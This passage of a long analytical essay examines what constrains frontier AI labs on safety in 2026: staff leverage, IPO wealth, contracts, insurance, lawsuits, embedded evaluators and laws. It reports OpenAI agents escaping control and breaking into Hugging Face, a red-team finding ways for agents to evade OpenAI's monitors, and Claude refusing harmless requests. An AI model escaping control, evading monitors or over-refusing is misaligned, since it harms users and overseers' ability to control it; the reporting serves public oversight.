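But star researchers have lost such fights too. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a leader of Superalignment, and the company dissolved the team after he left. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in filing a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March. Google signed its own Pentagon contract about seven weeks later. Signing a brief puts much less pressure on an employer than threatening to resign, so Dean hasn't tested his full leverage, but his prestige alone evidently wasn't enough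 to stop the deal.

The clearest staff victory at a frontier lab was the revolt of November 2023, when hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Few of them were prominent individually, but there were many of them and they had another employer to go to. They used their power to defeat a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive. Powerful staff check management only when they disagree with it, and this helps safety only if they care about safety more than about whatever else divides them.

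Safety researchers probably have the most influence when other employees share their worries. Chief scientists and research leaders supported the July statement alongside safety staff, and a lab could hardly replace them all, even if AI took over the work of its junior safety researchers.

### When AI does the research

Automation already weakens some employees' position, even where AI can't yet do their jobs. An employee who expects to be replaceable in two years may be less willing to annoy an employer today. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who protested Project Maven, said companies hoped AI might replace engineers, and that cost-cutting had made collective action harder. A DeepMind researcher agreed that resisting management was harder while automation was shrinking the workforce.

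AI systems can now do part of safety research very well. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic researchers built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train ten common failures out of a model, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

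The agents' best methods also outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since each got only one attempt. But a company choosing whom to pay cares more about results than fairness, and agents can make many attempts cheaply.

All ten problems were well understood, and each had a score that showed whether a method worked. Much of safety research is deciding which problems to study and whether an argument is convincing, and success on scored problems is little evidence of skill at this.

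Poor judgement on such questions could be dangerous if a lab relied on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a program in which AI agents help to align their own successors. Even honest agents might produce a persuasive case that the next model is safe, with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and the lab would then be wrongly confident in the model's safety. This could happen because many of the tasks have no clear right answer and are hard to supervise.

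Researchers' bargaining power depends on whether managers believe they can be replaced. Executives who can't tell a sound safety case from a merely persuasive one may think AI can replace their safety staff long before it can, so those staff could lose their bargaining power while the company still badly needs them. Capabilities researchers may be vulnerable for a different reason, since much of their work produces scores that agents can try to improve, as in Anthropic's experiment.

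Dempsey's 12 to 18 months could therefore be about right for researchers who fix known, measurable failures, but too short for those who judge whether a model is safe. Automation may also leave a lab dependent on a few people who direct large numbers of agents. Losing any of them would seriously harm the lab, but a company can satisfy a few people with money or flattery more easily than it can satisfy hundreds.

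### Forty-four million dollars each

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR, an average of about $44 million each. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. But recent recruits may own no shares yet, because shares start to vest (become the employee's own) only after six months.

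Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. For someone with average holdings, that was about $4.4 million before tax, enough to live on without another job. Anthropic had already let people who had worked there for at least a year sell shares to outside investors in February, in a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

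This kind of wealth makes it easier to resign. Employees who leave normally keep their vested shares and give up only the rest. Axios noted that other researchers who quit over safety had presumably waited until their stock vested. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made his sincerity harder to question, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Employees with more shares also have more to lose if they win an argument for delay. Suppose an average employee sold 10% of their shares on the first day and kept about $39 million worth. If staff then persuade Anthropic to delay a model and the price falls by 5%, that employee loses about $2 million. Quitting quietly would not reduce the value of their vested shares. The listing may therefore give staff both more freedom to leave and a stronger reason not to make trouble, which is a bad combination for safety.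 Roberto Tallarita and Cornell professor Sarah Kreps both told NPR that the money could change how employees approach their work.

An employee who already has $4 million and thinks AI might kill everyone may mind losing $2 million less than others would. Anthropic's employees also have some experience of losing money, because the share price has fallen. Nolan reported on 28 November that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion since the first day of trading, so the $232 billion estimate is already out of date.

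Anthropic's leaders also worry about the effect of wealth. The company has reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they wouldn't be happy, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The question may discourage people who care only about money, but it is easy to prepare for, and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

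Before the listing, Anthropic also considered making all staff sell their shares on preset schedules, a rule that usually applies only to executives and certain finance and legal staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. Such schedules would make it harder for an employee who learned of a failed safety test to sell before the public heard about it, but employees would still want a high share price at their next scheduled sale.

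### Asking for rights instead of favours

Some Google DeepMind staff have sought influence that doesn't depend on how much the company needs them at any given moment. In May 2026, they asked Google to recognise two unions for about 1,000 people connected with its London office. Members of one of the unions, the Communication Workers Union, had backed the bid by 98%, but DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. Google replied that the process was at an early stage.

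The staff wanted Google to restore its old promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. Strikes would no longer put pressure on Google once AI could do the strikers' jobs. An ethics body with real powers could still constrain the company after that, if the staff obtained it while Google still needed them. A right to refuse could last as long, but it would only spare employees from doing work they object to, since Google could give that work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI system.

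## Safety requirements built into contracts, insurance and law

An ethics body at Google would outlast employees' bargaining power only if the company couldn't easily abolish it. Dempsey's remedy of certification, service contracts and liability would also make safety harder to drop, because under each of them dropping it would cost money. Whether such a requirement works depends on who can enforce it, how much a breach costs, and whether the lab can get out of it without anyone else's consent.

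### What business customers can demand

Business software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes for damage, often at about a year's fees. Suppose a customer pays $2 million a year for an AI agent that has a 0.5% chance each year of destroying records worth $30 million. The usual cap limits the lab's liability to $2 million, so halving the risk saves it an expected $5,000 a year. If the customer negotiates a $20 million cap, halving the risk saves the lab $50,000. Across 10,000 such customers, the higher cap raises the saving from $50 million a year to $500 million, which would pay for a lot of reliability work. The lab can't weaken a signed contract on its own, but it can offer worse terms at renewal.

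Labs have already accepted wider liability for copyright infringement. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI began promising to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, and Anthropic soon did the same. Buyers were worried about a specific risk that they could describe to a lawyer. They seem less likely to negotiate over the risk that a model might deceive its developers.

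There is little direct evidence that businesses pay extra for safety. Anthropic's success shows at least that a reputation for caution doesn't drive them away. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company was winning the AI race and had two consecutive profitable quarters. But many customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code. Amodei claims only that customers and job candidates "sometimes" push other labs to copy a responsible practice. The Pentagon, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for the limits it set and gave the work to a rival.

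Certification could help buyers who care about safety but can't judge it. Many businesses won't buy software from a company without a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the company's security controls. No law requires the report, but a supplier that lets it lapse loses sales. AI has a roughly similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard covers how a company manages AI risks, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

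A certificate for the model itself would need a reliable test. An auditor can count how often an agent deletes the wrong files, but Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Labs publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. A certificate based on such scores could do harm if customers took it as proof that the model is safe.

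### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurers can charge less to customers who use safer AI. Suppose 10,000 businesses insure themselves against a $500,000 loss caused by an AI agent. If the agent causes that loss at 1% of them each year, the insurer pays 100 claims and needs at least $5,000 from each customer. If a better agent causes it at only 0.2%, the insurer pays 20 claims and needs at least $1,000 from each. One year of data is enough to show the difference, and the insurer can then offer a discount to anyone who uses the better agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, takes roughly this approach, combining a safety standard for agents with audits and insurance.

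Many established insurers have moved in the other direction. In late 2025, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion can still put some pressure on the labs, because a customer without cover has more reason to insist on a better contract. But it removes an insurer who might have inspected the customer's safeguards.

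Insurers' main worry is that many AI losses could happen at once. House fires mostly happen one at a time, but thousands of companies may rely on the same AI model, so a single fault could affect them all. If one faulty update caused the $500,000 loss at all 10,000 businesses, the insurer would owe $5 billion at once, after collecting perhaps $10 million in premiums. Insurers could not cover the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier examples at any price, because all the property and casualty insurers in the United States together have roughly $1 trillion in capital.

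A lab that dislikes an insurer's conditions can also go uninsured. Anthropic raised enough in November to pay any ordinary claim itself. The government could make insurance compulsory, as it did for nuclear power in 1957. Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all reactor operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The pool gives operators a financial reason to watch one another. But the law also limits the industry's liability to about that total, so operators would pay nothing more for damage above it.

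### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can make a company pay for harm even if no contract or insurance policy covers it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two main claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving the public about its safeguards. The other is that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs the public.

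According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company removes protections from models during training and experiments, and that it missed obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

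California is asking for $2,500 per violation, so the total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, 80 of them would bring a penalty of $200,000. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would raise the penalty to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works. A court order to change might matter more than the money, because it could cover the company's internal testing, where no customer has a contract to enforce.

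Public nuisance law has an advantage over most liability claims because a state can sue over a danger to the public before it has killed anyone, so a near miss can be enough. But these suits can take many years. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A lab that expects to reach AGI in three years would have little reason to fear a judgment that far off, though a judge can impose temporary orders much sooner.

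OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is a poor defence if the whole industry is careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats without weather radios, a US appeals court held that common practice doesn't settle what care is reasonable. That principle helps against a race to the bottom, because a lab can't excuse a shortcut by proving that its rivals took it too. But the suit could also lead other labs to write less down, because much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from OpenAI's own reports.

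Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that labs should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers liability vital but insufficient because "the incentives do not line up." According to Shavell's analysis, they don't line up because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

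### Misleading investors about safety

Anthropic's listing gave its new shareholders a way to sue it over safety. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic and the other sellers sold about 1.13 billion shares at $83. If a safety claim in the statement was exposed as false and the price fell to $60, buyers could seek up to about $26 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. Anthropic can't undo this liability, but it expires three years after the offering.

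Boeing has faced a claim of this kind. In 2022, it paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $200 million to settle charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. The penalty was about 1% of what the grounding cost the company. Private claims by shareholders can be larger, and executives want to avoid being sued.

Securities law punishes a company for lying about danger but doesn't require it to be safe. A lab could comply by warning investors that it may release models before it understands them. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, so lawyers have a reason to keep a lab's statements vague. More generally, a lab that secretly breaks a public promise risks a lawsuit, but it can usually withdraw the promise openly without becoming liable to anyone.

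Candid disclosure can, however, protect a lab that chooses caution. Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and said it expected to continue its political advocacy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Shareholders who lose money because of such a backlash will have trouble arguing that they weren't warned.

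### Evaluators inside the company

Contracts and lawsuits work better if someone outside the lab knows what happens inside it. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

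Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner in embedded evaluation on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits there that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying its own evaluator and has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies had already announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, which gives Accenture another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

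There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

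The non-profit evaluator METR got access to Anthropic's internal AI tools in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and names SecureBio as another evaluator.

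The first results came out on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and did so at the top of the page. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check METR's reasoning.

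METR also assessed Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two but the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was, and outsiders learned this only because METR had read both versions.

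In May, METR (2026) published a review of the matching section in Anthropic's February Risk Report, as well as an updated version of that review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated, and promised another review if any other changes materially affected its opinions.

Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The criticism of METR's authority is correct and more serious than the criticism of its independence, since even honest evaluators can't do much if the lab denies them access.

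Anthropic's evaluators lack the legal powers of American bank supervisors, who can demand records and whose agencies can fine a bank, order it to change its practices or remove its executives. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Even such powers aren't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it and had not forced it to act in time.

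Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. Until a law requires such evaluators, the company can end the arrangement at any time. If it did so just after a critical report, the only penalty would be embarrassment.

### The laws in force

Several laws already bind the largest labs, with penalties of very different sizes.

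| Law | Main duties for frontier labs | Largest penalty | Enforcer and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general, from January 2027 |
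| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models; secure them; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, with powers to fine since August 2026 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. If a lab would lose $20 billion by delaying a model to follow its own framework, a $1 million penalty for releasing it anyway is one twenty-thousandth of that loss. The lab would also face bad publicity and further lawsuits. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be its most useful provision, because it covers statements to the public as well as to investors.

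California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published framework but lets the lab decide what the framework contains. The lab can rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, though it bars a lab from ignoring a promise that is still in its framework.

The European law is harder to satisfy with paperwork. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, and the Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market. A 2026 revision postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It left in place the duties on developers of the most capable models. Still, the postponement shows that governments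 can loosen a law under pressure before it takes full effect.

In the United States, the greater threat to state laws is federal pre-emption, where Congress replaces them with a national rule or forbids them. Supporters argue that developers can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies. Mowshowitz notes that newer pre-emption proposals at least offer some federal regulation in return, but he would let federal law overrule states only on the specific matters it covers.

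The September White House accord carries no fines, but a state or the Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception claim against a company that falsely claimed to be complying. The FTC already has an inquiry into Anthropic.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals for regulation have become much stricter. In 2025, Anthropic supported laws that required little beyond disclosure, and it later backed a similar bill in Illinois. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside experts would test powerful models for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release.

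On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, some of which would also cover what labs do before any release.

1. Labs would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.
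3. Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A lab would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The law would pace AI development in general. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

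He thinks any federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. A legal requirement would make rivals wait too, without the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also proposes AI policy, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group supported the risk assessments, testing, evaluators and waiting period, but wanted a longer wait. Its forecasting model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait for every improved AI model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and the same forecasting model suggests that keeping it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively.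 These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and the process being modeled has not yet been observed.

Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about what a slowdown by the United States alone can achieve. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks it would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, then resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

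Who is right depends on how hard alignment is. American law could provide most of the necessary time if, as Amodei believes, a year or two would be enough. If Lifland is right, the five principles would make the labs more careful but leave the main danger in place. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds. This preference deserves serious consideration because computing power is easier to measure than safety, and Cotra has doubts about measuring the risk of losing control.

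A government that can block models could use that power unfairly. Anthropic told investors that officials might apply rules to it selectively because of its views, and Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputes over decisions under any procedure, but would still rather give the power to the government than leave it with the companies.

### How hard each one is to undo

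The table runs from the easiest for a lab to escape to the hardest.

| Device | Who enforces it | Cost of breaking it | Risks it covers best | How a lab could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody directly | Embarrassment | Weak internal controls | Withdraw |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab itself | Embarrassment | Hidden problems in training and testing | End their access |
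| Insurance | Insurers | Higher premiums or no cover | Frequent, moderate losses | Bear its own losses |
| Contracts and certification | Customers | Damages up to a cap; lost sales | Faults that hurt customers | Offer weaker terms at renewal |
| State AI laws | Attorneys general | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million | False or broken safety promises | Rewrite its framework, or persuade Congress to pre-empt the law |
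| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of revenue; loss of the market | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | Leave Europe, or persuade the EU to amend the law |
| General liability and securities law | States, victims and investors | Damages up to the company's value | Harm that a court can trace; false statements | Persuade lawmakers to grant immunity |

Liability comes last because it doesn't depend on any law written for AI, and victims and investors in most other industries rely on it too. Lawmakers can still remove it. In 2005, for example, Congress shielded gun makers from many lawsuits, including some already in court.

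Dempsey favours contracts and certification, which are in the middle of the table and would help most with everyday reliability. Customers and insurers can put a price on a deleted database because they see many of them, but not on a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody could collect the damages afterwards. Someone therefore needs the power to stop a model before it causes a catastrophe. The European Commission has part of that power over models on the EU market, and California is asking a judge to change how OpenAI works. No American statute yet lets a regulator stop a lab from training a model or using it internally.

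## What the companies did when safety had a price

No American regulator can yet stop a lab from training a model, so restraint still depends on the labs. Their executives often promise it, but decisions that reduce a company's revenue, delay its work or weaken its competitive position are better evidence. Labs made several such decisions in 2026, though nearly all of them also made some commercial sense, and in earlier years labs had hurried when it suited them.

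### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said it had taken two months of testing to find some dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests with a clear score, but less so for finding dangers nobody has thought of.

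Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without publishing any safety results, and released a short document about six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't check this while people were already using the model. Both companies put the launch date ahead of letting others see the results first, though the delays don't prove that the tests were poor. Google was publicly traded while OpenAI and xAI were private, so the haste had no obvious connection with the stock market.

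### Anthropic refuses the military's terms

Anthropic's most expensive refusal arose from a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Department of War awarded it in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

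Anthropic believed that Claude couldn't carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

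Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite conclusions about them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but noted that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than other models and had kept pursuing a contract after the blacklisting, telling Anthropic "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

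On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic replied that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

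The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. When the Washington court declined in April to suspend the designation, however, it saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", MeriTalk reported. The cost is disputed, but Amodei had heard Hegseth's threat before he refused, so he knowingly risked far more than the contract.

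The refusal also won Anthropic admirers and took Claude to the top of Apple's app chart, but Amodei couldn't have counted on that in advance. The dispute is therefore the best evidence so far that a frontier lab will accept a serious commercial risk for a principle.

The dispute is weaker evidence about how a lab would behave near AGI, because Anthropic was still private and the argument was about what a customer could do with an existing model, not about delaying a stronger one. The restrictions were also only contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used Claude.

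OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown. Altman said he had wanted to calm the dispute, and the company argued that keeping control of its own safeguards would protect similar limits. Those reasons may be sincere, but the deal also gave OpenAI a customer that its closest rival had just lost. Hegseth could punish one lab with little loss to the department because another was ready to replace it. Customers and staff later protested, and OpenAI had to renegotiate the deal.

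Anthropic has been more flexible about refusals that annoyed other customers. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In March 2024, the company advertised Claude 3 as much less likely to refuse harmless requests, after users had complained about such refusals from Claude 2.1. Neither change necessarily made anyone less safe, since refusing harmless requests or turning away a public health agency protects nobody. But customers also complain about refusals that guard against real danger, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind a company has cut back.

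### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations instead of selling the model to everyone. Most of them build or protect important software, and the aim was to let them repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic also promised the organisations up to $100 million of free use.

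Anthropic gave up the revenue it would have earned from other customers, and it hasn't published an estimate of that amount. The restriction on models of this kind lasted at most seven months, because Mythos 5.2 was publicly available from 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Anthropic probably gained a good deal as well. In its announcement, it told every large business that it had an extraordinary model for a problem they all worried about. A limited release also suits a lab without enough computing power to serve everyone, and reduces its risk of being blamed for a wave of attacks. By August, as Judge Lin pointed out, the government that had blacklisted Anthropic was discussing using Mythos in sensitive settings. The safe choice fit the company's interests unusually well here because the danger was easy to demonstrate and could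 have appeared within weeks of a release.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI stopped training models after its agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also added security controls, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause.

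OpenAI has not said what the two-week pause cost. If its training compute cost $20 billion a year and sat idle, the pause would have wasted about $770 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the machines for other work. Continuing could have cost much more, since a second break-in would have made further lawsuits and stricter rules more likely. Almost any company would have stopped in those circumstances, so the pause is little evidence that OpenAI would stop before something went visibly wrong.

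OpenAI had also left gaps in its precautions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), published by METR in October, examined how the company was monitoring its own agents in July. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

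Monitoring takes computing power and engineers' time, so OpenAI may have delayed monitoring to save both, or the company may have been building the system as fast as it could. To its credit, OpenAI gave the researchers deep access for three weeks, and it now monitors this kind of training for all its most capable models.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quoted him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". Altman seems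 to share part of Dempsey's view, namely that public shareholders make caution harder. But he also had an interest in making a late listing look responsible.

OpenAI was already considering a delay before the safety scare. In June, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly fallen sharply, and markets around the world were volatile, which are ordinary reasons to postpone a sale of shares.

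OpenAI may also have given up little by waiting to list. If it had sold 6% of the company at the $1 trillion valuation people were discussing in June, it would have raised $60 billion. It can still raise that money later. Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list, and if that is true, the delay wasn't much of a sacrifice.

The postponement did not slow down the company's products either. Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms the day before Altman's interview, and that its revenue from business customers grew 32% between June and July. Staying private may make it easier for OpenAI to make a costly safety decision in future, but staying private is not itself such a decision.

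### Anthropic's six-week delay

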